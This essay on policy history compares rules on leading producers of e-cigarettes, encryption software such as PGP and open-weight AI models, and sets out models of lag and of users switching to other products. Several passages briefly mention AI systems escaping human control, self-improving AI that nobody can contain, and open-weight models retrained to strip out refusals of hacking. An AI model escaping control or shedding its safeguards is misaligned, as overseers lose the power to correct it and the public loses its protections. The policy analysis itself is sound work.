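# Historical precedents for regulating the leading producers of fast-spreading technologies

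## Leading producers, followers and the aims of a rule

A rule on a new technology usually binds the first producers, because at that point nobody else can make the technology. Other firms and countries then learn how, some of them beyond the rule's reach, and people begin to disagree about whether the rule was worth having. Critics say it did little except hamper the firms that obeyed it, while supporters say its effects outlast those firms' lead. Governments have seen this pattern with encryption software, drug ingredients, ozone-destroying gases, consumer drones and colour copiers, and are seeing it again with artificial intelligence.

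### Leader, follower, lag and displacement

A leading producer, or leader, is a firm or country that can make a technology, or a version of it, that others cannot yet make. A follower is a firm or country that later makes the same technology or a comparable one, whether or not the rule applies to that follower. The lag is the time between the leader's version and a follower's comparable one. Displacement occurs when production or use moves to a place, supplier or method that the rule does not cover.

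E-cigarettes in the United States show all four. JUUL, a slim device that takes replaceable cartridges of nicotine solution, had become the leading US brand by 2017, according to *Use of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems or Cigarette Smoking*. *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* reports that it accounted for about 75% of all e-cigarette sales by December 2018. JUUL was a leader in a loose sense, since other firms could make cartridge devices but had none that teenagers wanted as much. In January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would prioritise enforcement against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. *Puff Bars, Tobacco Policy Evasion, and Nicotine Dependence* explains that the agency wanted to keep some products available for adults trying to give up cigarettes, so it targeted the type of product that JUUL sold and exempted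 disposable devices.

Puff Bar, a disposable device, used the same kind of nicotine salts as JUUL and came in more than 20 flavours, including pink lemonade, according to *Leading Topics in Twitter Discourse on JUUL and Puff Bar Products*. *Detecting changes in tobacco product marketplace prominence*, by the FDA researchers Pitts, Trigger and Kelley (2024), traced its rise through sales, web visits and Twitter posts, all of which began to climb in late 2019 or early 2020. Measured by popularity, the lag was therefore two to three years. In 2021 Puff Bar was the brand young Americans used most.

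Sales figures clearly show a shift to disposables, but it is harder to attribute that shift to the rule. Between February 2020 and July 2022 disposables went from 29.9% to 49.6% of units sold, according to *e-Cigarette Tobacco Flavors, Public Health, and Toxicity*. But the earlier sales data in *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* show disposables gaining from August 2019, months before the FDA acted, and JUUL had itself withdrawn its fruit and dessert flavours in November 2019. A second shift followed, from tobacco-derived to synthetic nicotine. In July 2020 the FDA told Puff Bar's maker to take its products off the market. The brand disappeared for a while, then returned with synthetic nicotine, which *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes* describes as a way round the agency's rules. The FDA gained authority over nicotine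 from sources other than tobacco only in March 2022.

This evidence does not settle whether the FDA's flavour policy failed. Users can move to a follower's product while the total number of users falls, and *Online Interest in Elf Bar in the United States* notes that vaping among young Americans has declined since peaking in 2019. That decline is hard to attribute to the policy, however, because the policy took effect within weeks of a rise in the federal minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21.

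The lag between the first sale of a new product and the arrival of competitors shortened greatly during the twentieth century. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured this lag for 46 major innovations. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

A lag can also mean two different things, and a regulator needs to know which. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of two countries competing in AI, separates them. Calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop dead and still be ahead. They come apart because the follower may move more slowly than the leader once did, or faster, since it can learn from work already done. In the model the follower's rate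 of progress is

$$\dot{F}_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

where $F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ the follower's, and $\delta$ the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. Set $\delta$ at 0.1, say, and stop the leader. Borrowed knowledge alone then halves the gap in about seven months, but it never closes the gap completely; to overtake, the follower needs research of its own. The model starts from a calendar lag of six months, which is an assumption and not a measurement. What matters for a rule is the catch-up time, because a rule that slows the leader spends it.

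### Five aims

A rule can have at least five different aims. People who call a rule a failure often judge it by one aim when it may have had another.

The most ambitious aim of a rule is to deny a capability to somebody altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Even a denial rule this strict can fail once a producer elsewhere offers something as good.

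A less ambitious aim is to delay the spread of a capability, on the assumption that it will spread eventually. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that slower spread leaves time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the front and coordination among them gets harder. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds another use for that time. The developers with the most computing power will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, and they could use their models to find security holes before weaker models in other hands can exploit them. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do with it, and is very small if nobody repairs anything.

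A rule can also aim to make a product safer for the people around it without trying to keep it from anyone. In July 1993, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted a standard requiring disposable and novelty lighters to resist small children. At the time, children under five playing with lighters caused more than 5,000 house fires and 150 deaths a year. Child-resistant lighters don't stop adult arsonists, but this isn't considered a failure of the standard, because its purpose is to prevent fires started by small children. The standard also covers imported lighters, so foreign followers must meet it to sell to American customers.

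Other rules aim to produce information. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports from AI developers, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. The newsletter favours regulation but has doubts about this bill. The Act's full licensing scheme would reach only companies with very large revenues and AI budgets, so that part is almost by definition a rule on leading producers.

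The last aim is to make misuse traceable. A number plate helps the police find the car of a driver who flees an accident, provided the driver left the plate on, but it does not stop the driver from fleeing.

A rule can fail to restrict access to a technology and still produce safety information that applies to followers' products. Suppose that only one firm makes a pocket laser strong enough to engrave wood. Its government lets it sell only to licensed workshops and requires it to measure and publish the distance at which a stray beam can injure an eye. The firm reports 40 metres. Eighteen months later, a factory abroad starts selling a laser of the same power and wavelength by post to anyone. The rule has then failed to keep such lasers from the public. But the 40-metre figure also applies to the imported laser, because the beam is the same, so schools, eye clinics and airport police can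 use it even though the foreign factory never measured it.

Two points in this example matter for real cases. The information stayed useful only because the follower's product resembled the leader's. If the beam had been different, the police would have been working from the wrong number. We also can't tell whether the rule delayed the foreign factory, because no record shows when it would have opened without the rule.

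### Three ways of spreading

How much a rule on the leader can do depends heavily on how the technology reaches everyone else.

Copying is the cheapest way for followers to obtain what a leading producer has made. A program or a published text costs almost nothing to reproduce, and the person who copies it need not understand how it was made. The only remaining cost is that of using the copy. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal for more American releases, says that when anyone may download an AI model, every company with servers can offer it, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Once something has been published, a government can't recall it and can only stop later publications.

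Independent manufacture costs a good deal more. A chemical company that wants to sell a rival's product has to work out the process and build a plant. The economist Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, collected figures from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. He counted all of an imitator's costs, from applied research and pilot plants to production start-up and marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long, which gave them a real advantage but still left them with substantial costs. These figures cover only legal imitation in four industries, are more than forty years old, and varied widely from product to product.

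In Mansfield's sample, patents usually raised the cost of imitation only modestly. The increase was less than 20% for 23 of the 33 products on which he had estimates, though the cost at least doubled for six. Patents had a bigger effect in drugs than in other industries. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented innovations in the sample within four years.

The third way is to buy the leader's product. Someone who wants to fly a drone or print in colour doesn't need to become a producer. The buyer pays the retail price, learns nothing about how to make the product, and gets whatever limits the leader has built into it. A rule on the leader therefore reaches unusually far, as long as buyers have no good alternative and leave the limits in place.

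Renting is a form of displacement that governments have found awkward to regulate. The United States' earlier controls on advanced computing chips covered physical shipments to certain countries, but customers there could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, responded in November 2026 with a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round its restrictions (BIS 2026).

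### Open-weight models and the older cases

Current AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the models on data. Most of the leading US companies keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. The developer may still keep the training data, the full code and the training process private, as Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) points out. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them or add safeguards to existing copies.

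Open-weight models therefore spread by both copying and manufacture. People copy an existing model to use it, but building the next one still takes a great deal of computing power. Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a better one's answers, falls somewhere between copying and manufacture.

The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August 2026 White House officials told American AI companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing under a new safety framework. Xinhua reports that American open-weight models are also exempt, at least at first, and that the tests will cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack and defence abilities. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The framework is voluntary, but its demands fall only on the leading producers.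 It came weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that shook investors' confidence in the American lead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI and Google, have signed a letter against any new restrictions on open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Others think the argument over open models is a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) calls for outside regulation to stop development at the frontier and says this requires no ban on open weights. He discloses that he works for a company that serves such models.

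Researchers seeking precedents for AI governance have looked most closely at nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and advised caution about using encryption as a model for governing accessible but risky AI. Nuclear weapons are an odd match for something that people can download, because they need scarce material and large plants and have spread slowly. Technologies that quickly spread beyond their first makers offer a harder test of a rule on leading producers.

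Two such cases involve copying. In the 1990s the United States required licences for the export of strong encryption, while PGP, a free program for encrypting email, circulated on the Internet. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The dispute concerned dual-use research, meaning work useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

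Four more precedents concern manufacturing. Governments control precursors, the chemicals from which illicit laboratories make drugs such as methamphetamine. American law allows the maker of a generic drug to rely on the evidence of safety and effectiveness that the original maker had to produce. The FDA inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, led to a worldwide ban on producing CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam.

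Most people who buy drones or copiers buy the leader's product. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built in limits on where its drones could fly, and American regulators later required most drones to broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID. Manufacturers of copiers, printers and image software have built banknote detectors into their products. A related question is whether a default setting, the way a product behaves when its user changes nothing, stays in place after the rule that led a firm to adopt it has gone.

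## The argument that such rules are futile and the argument that their effects last

According to the futility view, a rule on leading producers achieves little once followers it does not cover offer the same capability. According to the persistence view, some of what the rule produced, such as time or information, keeps its value after the lead is gone. The two views can be reconciled, because a government that loses all control over who has a technology may still benefit from having had some control for, say, eighteen months.

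### The futility view, step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Followers will soon have the capability that the rule covers.
2. The rule does not reach those followers.
3. The people whom the regulator wants to stop will switch to a follower's version.
4. The rule costs the leaders something.
5. The rule therefore brings cost without benefit.

There is fairly good evidence that followers in AI arrive soon after the leaders. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general gap at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. Hedlin says the gap is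 narrowing, while danielms thinks it is probably widening, at least in general intelligence and in the ability to do AI research.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains why followers keep catching up with where the leader used to be. Let $p = f_t(i)$ be the performance that an investment of $i$ dollars in computing buys at time $t$. Better chips and better algorithms raise the whole curve, so that

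$$f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i)$$

for every $i$. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, and more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys more performance than before, so the biggest spenders move on to something new. The exception is a task with a ceiling. Once a program reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, further spending gains the leader almost nothing and everyone else draws level.

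The effect on a rule depends on the rule's target. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes frontier targets, meaning the most advanced systems at any given moment, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Falling costs soon defeat a rule aimed at a fixed capability, but they weaken a rule aimed at the frontier much less because the frontier moves with the leaders. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some rules. It would be false in a particular case if a follower stayed behind for many years or the cost of imitation stopped falling.

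Whether a rule reaches the followers is partly a legal question. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay opposing export controls on AI, notes that the US government can restrict exports to a Chinese laboratory by putting it on the Entity List, but that this does not stop an American from downloading the laboratory's model. A ban on the file under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials. He thinks restrictions on services and transactions would fare better in court. That leaves some room for a market-access rule, which applies to whatever firms sell in a territory, wherever they made it. Such a rule could cover a company that hosts a Chinese model for paying American customers, but not a stranger who posts the weights without selling anything. thezvi concludes that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model in all circumstances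 and deal with catastrophic risks.

A follower's own government may also impose limits. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chinese president Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. However, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. Premise 2 would be false if followers obeyed a market-access rule or if their governments copied the leader's rule at home.

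The claim about switching has the least evidence. Astral Codex Ten quotes the popular version, that when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI. This assumes that everyone who misuses AI is determined enough to look for another route when a safeguard (a feature built into a product to prevent or trace harmful use) blocks the first one. Casual users give up instead. Switching also takes some effort, since certain open models need specialised hardware, though Hedlin points out that others run on a personal device. How many would-be attackers are determined and how many are casual is a factual question, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI. Records showing that most blocked users stopped trying would refute premise 3.

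Almost every rule burdens someone, but not always the leaders. Hindustan Times observes that chip controls, mandatory safety testing and crackdowns on distillation favour whoever already owns the computing power. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two authors, argues that limits on release burden toolmakers and ordinary users rather than criminals. Premise 4 would fail for a rule that only required what the leaders were already doing.

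The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. They imply only that the rule will at some point stop keeping the capability from misusers, and it could still do good before then, or good of another kind. With some extra work, the premises could support the claim that the rule's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits, but someone would have to estimate both to establish that.

### A simple model of switching

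Switching is a matter of degree, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on the degree. Let $N$ be the number of would-be misusers, $c$ the share of them that the leader's safeguard stops if they meet it, and $m$ the share who have moved to a follower's product that lacks the safeguard. If each person attempts one harmful use, the safeguard prevents

$$P = N \times c \times (1 - m)$$

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers and a safeguard stops 80% of those who encounter it. If 10% have moved to products without the safeguard, it prevents 720 harmful uses. If 90% have moved, it prevents 80. The safeguard prevents a ninth as many harmful uses in the second case, even though it still stops 80% of the people who encounter it.

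This count gives a prank and an attack on a hospital equal weight. Suppose only 10% switch, but they cause 90% of the harm. The 900 who stay cause the other 10%, and the safeguard stops 80% of that. It then prevents 72% of the harmful uses but only 8% of the harm. Whether real cases look like this depends on who does the damage. With child-resistant lighters, the danger comes from small children, who don't look for another brand when they can't light one.

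The two shares can also rise together, because a stricter safeguard blocks more misuse but annoys more people into leaving. If $c$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and $m$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the number of harmful uses prevented falls from 720 to 665.

Time also matters, because $m$ starts near zero and climbs as followers arrive. Suppose that there are 1,000 attempted harmful uses each month, that nobody can switch for six months, and that 90% switch after that. Over two years the safeguard prevents $6 \times 800 + 18 \times 80 = 6{,}240$ of 24,000. More than three quarters of that benefit comes in the first six months, so anyone who looks only at the second year will see very little of it. But the formula also overstates the benefit of delay, since it counts an attack as prevented when the attacker may have waited for the follower's model. A six-month delay makes no difference to an attacker who is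 willing to wait, unless the target is harder to hit by then.

### How the effects could last

Delay is therefore most useful when somebody uses it to prepare. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her examples include teaching critical infrastructure operators about the attacks to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though she says she is no expert in either field and offers them as a sketch. A government can lengthen the buffer by temporarily slowing the spread of a capability. It can also anticipate the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people trying to make a bioweapon.

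Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) start from a similar worry in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so they urge governments to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread will do. In the model above, this could matter more than blocking misuse. If 90% of misusers have moved to a follower, the safeguard stops 80 of the 1,000 harmful uses and the other 920 succeed. Preparation that halves the damage from each of those 920 reduces harm as much as preventing 460 of them.

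Preparation can fail if the buffer is too short or nobody does the work. Toner concedes that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some fields may favour attackers whatever defenders do. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. If defences are no better when the followers arrive than when the leader first had the capability, the delay has achieved nothing.

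Inherited information is evidence or warnings that the leader had to produce and that followers then rely on or must copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that the main task of rules on frontier AI, at least for now, is arguably to help the public and the government understand the risks. They also warn that if a law's duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous property in its model, the developer has a reason not to look. They would rather attach the duties to the company, for example to any developer that spends more than \$1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This route fails if the follower's product is too unlike the leader's, as in the laser example, or if nobody reads the findings.

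Norms can influence people who are never inspected. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale. Even so, only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. The convention's defenders infer that it has probably greatly reduced the effect of these weapons on world affairs. That seems plausible, but armies may also have disliked the weapons because they are hard to aim, and the convention binds every state that joins it, not only the leading producers. A norm's influence would look doubtful if followers who had never accepted it behaved just like those who had, or if everyone dropped it as soon as it cost them money.

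A default can outlast the rule that required it if neither the leading firm nor its customers bother to change it. Followers may also copy the setting along with the rest of the design. Open-weight models are a hard case because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, anyone can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. The default then restrains only people who don't take the trouble to retrain the model. Evidence that firms reverted soon after a rule ended, or that most users had already switched the setting off, would refute the claim that defaults last.

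Finally, a rule may leave behind better ways to detect what followers do. Tests written for the leader's product may work on a follower's, and inspectors learn what to look for. Leaders can also catch followers copying them. According to Stout, a company that sells access to its model sees account creation, payment signals and query patterns long before any regulator can. Stout reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This shows that leaders can detect copying, but Anthropic had commercial reasons to look, so it is little evidence about whether a rule would make leaders better at it. This route to a lasting effect also fails if followers' violations go undetected or if nobody acts on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring of the data centres where developers train models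 to become less practical as training gets cheaper.

### Who holds which view about AI

Stout comes closest to the futility view. He calls the US restrictions on chips expensive speed bumps, says that export controls at best gain time, and wants the government to abandon those that fail. But he also wants the firms that provide access to models to detect and stop abuse, which would make the leading laboratories among the first to take on new responsibilities.

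The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in July 2026, says that permanently blocking Chinese open-weight models is unworkable, because their makers have a vast home market, and undesirable, because many American firms and researchers rely on them. It says China's shortage of chips and American action against distillation gain "months, or a year at most". It also argues that holding back several generations of models would be dangerous, because the few people with access would gain great power and the eventual release would come as a shock. But it supports a period of evaluation before each release, followed by staggered access for trusted institutions, and favors making this arrangement formal.

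Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against non-proliferation, meaning limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think such limits are infeasible, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and brittle, because a single leak can defeat a policy that depends on restricting access. A market with few models is also fragile, since a flaw in one model can expose every application that uses it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. They also think transparency requirements for developers and adverse event reporting would help whatever AI turns out to be. In their 2026 essay, they put the gap between frontier and public models at a few months at most, but still allow that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders time.

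Toner agrees that trying to prevent misuse through long-term non-proliferation would be ineffective and would threaten freedom, but she welcomes a lag of months or years before open equivalents appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and that rules on the largest developers would then be inadequate. They argue that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for the less advanced models.

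None of these writers thinks every rule on leaders is useless. They disagree about how long a delay must be to justify its drawbacks, and about which danger matters most. danielms thinks the main danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to build it. If he is right, how far the followers lag matters little to whether to regulate the leaders now. Toner likewise says that her argument covers misuse by people and not loss of control over AI systems, a danger to which she is much less confident that society can adapt as it goes.

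### Reading a case as evidence

History can test these claims only roughly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a rule, and the rule may have caused part of the lag. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and three colleagues on the 2007 "China Rule", a US export control. They found that it reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also pushed the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies. Such a rule could slow followers at first and speed them up later, and counting the months until a follower appears would miss both effects.

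The best way to estimate what would have happened without a rule is to compare the products or firms it covered with similar ones it did not. Comparing the years before and after the rule is weaker because governments often legislate just after a disaster. The Economist gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which followed the Panic of 1907. The years after a disaster would often be calmer even without a new rule, so a before-and-after comparison can make the rule look more effective than it was.

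A government's decision to narrow a proposed rule is also poor evidence of whether the rule would have worked. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a 1995 US bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the Internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The change shows that legislators thought the first draft went too far, but not how many bombs it would have prevented.

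Failures are also better known than successes, because nothing newsworthy happens when a safeguard works. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it reflects the press's choices about what counts as news. If half of 20 rules worked, but reporters covered nine of the failures and only two of the successes, a reader of those eleven cases would conclude that such rules fail about 80% of the time. Secrecy can bias the record the other way. While the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden, the convention against such weapons seemed to be working better than it was.

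Critics can judge a rule by an aim it did not have, and supporters can give it a modest new aim once the original one is out of reach. Evaluators can guard against both errors by taking the aim from what legislators and officials said before anyone knew the outcome, though people do not always give their real reasons. Toner finds that many advocates of non-proliferation talk about terrorists and hackers in public while worrying at least as much about AI systems escaping human control.

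A conclusion that is sound for one technology may not hold for another. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons why the nuclear comparison fails: AI has far more uses, it has no essential ingredient that governments can withhold, and its strategic effects are gradual. The lack of such an ingredient probably matters most here. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would begin by watching a few large plants and end up watching anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

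## Export controls on encryption and the spread of PGP

Encryption is a mathematical procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It requires no scarce material like uranium, and an ordinary computer can carry it out. Armies and intelligence agencies had it almost entirely to themselves until the 1970s, when IBM and a few academics brought it into the open. For the rest of the century, the US government used export licences to try to slow its spread. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, encryption should be an easy case for the futility view.

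### Key length

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion, and the ratio between them is

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

If an encryption method is well designed, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. Diffie and Landau (2002), in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, say that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key. An agency with 65,536 such computers could have done it in about a month.

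Encryption that protected a message for only a month was of little use against someone who wanted that particular message. But intelligence agencies also collect traffic in bulk, and they have a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each message. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have badly obstructed this work if a few percent of the world's messages had used it. The government therefore had reason to care about how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

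### The American rules

US law did not restrict the encryption that Americans could use at home, but exports needed permission. Until 1996 the State Department classed nearly all encryption as a munition and took advice on licences from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), courts could not review these classifications, and the department did not legally have to consider whether foreign firms already sold the same product.

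The government relaxed the limits in stages.

| Date | What firms could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits | An approved algorithm |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys | A promise to develop a key-recovery product within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, and longer keys for insurers, health organisations and some online merchants | A one-time government review |
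| January 2000 | Keys of any length | A technical review, with limits on some sales to governments and none allowed to embargoed countries |

Key recovery meant that someone other than the user kept a spare key and would give it to investigators who had a court order. In the first version, the Clipper chip of 1993, federal agencies would have kept the spare keys. Privacy groups and the computer industry objected strongly, and the government then proposed that private firms hold them instead. In late 1996 President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to build key recovery into their products.

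Clinton also explicitly rejected the futility view in his order. He determined that exporting encryption could damage national security even if foreign firms already sold, or seemed to sell, equivalent products, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). He then exempted encryption from the provisions requiring the Commerce Department to consider foreign availability. He also determined that nobody could examine the question in public without revealing classified information, so the public could not check his reasoning.

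### PGP

In June 1991 a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The software engineer Philip Zimmermann wrote it because he wanted ordinary people to be able to encrypt their email, and he released the program for free. The *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* gives his reason. A government has to steam open paper letters one at a time, which is too much work to do to everybody, but a computer can scan email for keywords on a vast scale without anyone noticing.

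PGP soon spread around the world. Americans could legally share it with each other, but sending it abroad without a licence was a federal crime, and the government regarded posting software on the Internet as an export. Zimmermann denied having posted it. His lawyer told The Irish Times (*Zimmermann case dropped*) that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" and never intentionally exported it.

US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, two months before the government announced the Clipper plan. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin think somebody may have encouraged Customs to remove an obstacle to that plan, though they have no direct evidence.

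While the investigation went on, MIT Press printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, admitted that it was a big volume of mostly boring code and said that his reasons for publishing it had to do with civil liberties. The book exploited a gap in the export rules, which barred PGP's source code in electronic form but not on paper. According to the *PGP FAQ*, a guide for users, the source code for version 5.0 later came out only as a book, and volunteers began scanning the pages to turn them back into software. An "international" edition of an earlier version already existed, built from code that someone had taken out of the United States illegally.

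On 11 January 1996 the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Jose announced, without giving reasons, that it would not prosecute anyone over the Usenet posting. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude that "the Internet is now free for export", according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a message on a mailing list for cryptography activists. The law had not changed, and because the case never reached a court, it set no legal precedent.

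PGP shows that the controls could not keep strong encryption from a determined user with an Internet connection, wherever that user lived. PGP had much less effect on everyone else. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and privacy groups involved in the disputes of the 1990s, and several remembered PGP as far too difficult for the average person. Zimmermann calls it the most widely used email encryption program in the world in his preface. That may well have been true, because so few people encrypted their email that a program could lead with a small number of users.

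Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected individuals and small companies to make exploitable mistakes in the encryption they wrote. He thought the NSA would gladly have let them write as much as they liked if companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue had agreed to write none. This suggests that the NSA worried mainly about encryption that people would get without seeking it out.

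### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data have changed, but not of encryption. He thought this was silly and wrote Snuffle, a simple program that used a hash function to encrypt data. After failing for several years to get permission to export the code, he sued the State Department in 1995 to challenge the rules.

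In April 1996 Judge Patel held that source code was speech under the First Amendment. She later struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. When the Commerce Department took over licensing and issued its own rules, she struck those down too. In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one.

The panel objected mainly to how licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges considered "little better than no constraint at all". The process had no firm deadlines, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The dissenting judge replied that hardly anybody uses source code to express ideas and most people use it to protect their communications. He concluded that the rules regulated conduct.

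Bernstein's victory on appeal lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. The new export rules came out in January 2000, and the court sent the case back to the original panel to reconsider in light of them. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could put his code on his website.

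This left much unsettled. The panel's reasoning covered source code as cryptographers use it among themselves, but not necessarily the compiled program that a computer runs. It was also unclear whether a licensing scheme with deadlines and a right of appeal would have survived. Other courts disagreed about the basic question. A judge in Washington dismissed a challenge by the engineer Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk of code that anyone could already export in a printed book. In a third case, brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court ruled in April 2000 that source code was protected speech, but that what the code could do might still justify regulating it.

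### What the foreign products proved

Meanwhile, foreign companies were making encryption products that the American rules did not cover. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 such products from 35 countries in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms such as Triple DES, whose keys are at least 112 bits long. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

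Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Some of the increase in products may also come from better searching, because the team concentrated on finding new ones by searching the Web and appealing to mailing lists. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the team discovered a single company that sold five products.

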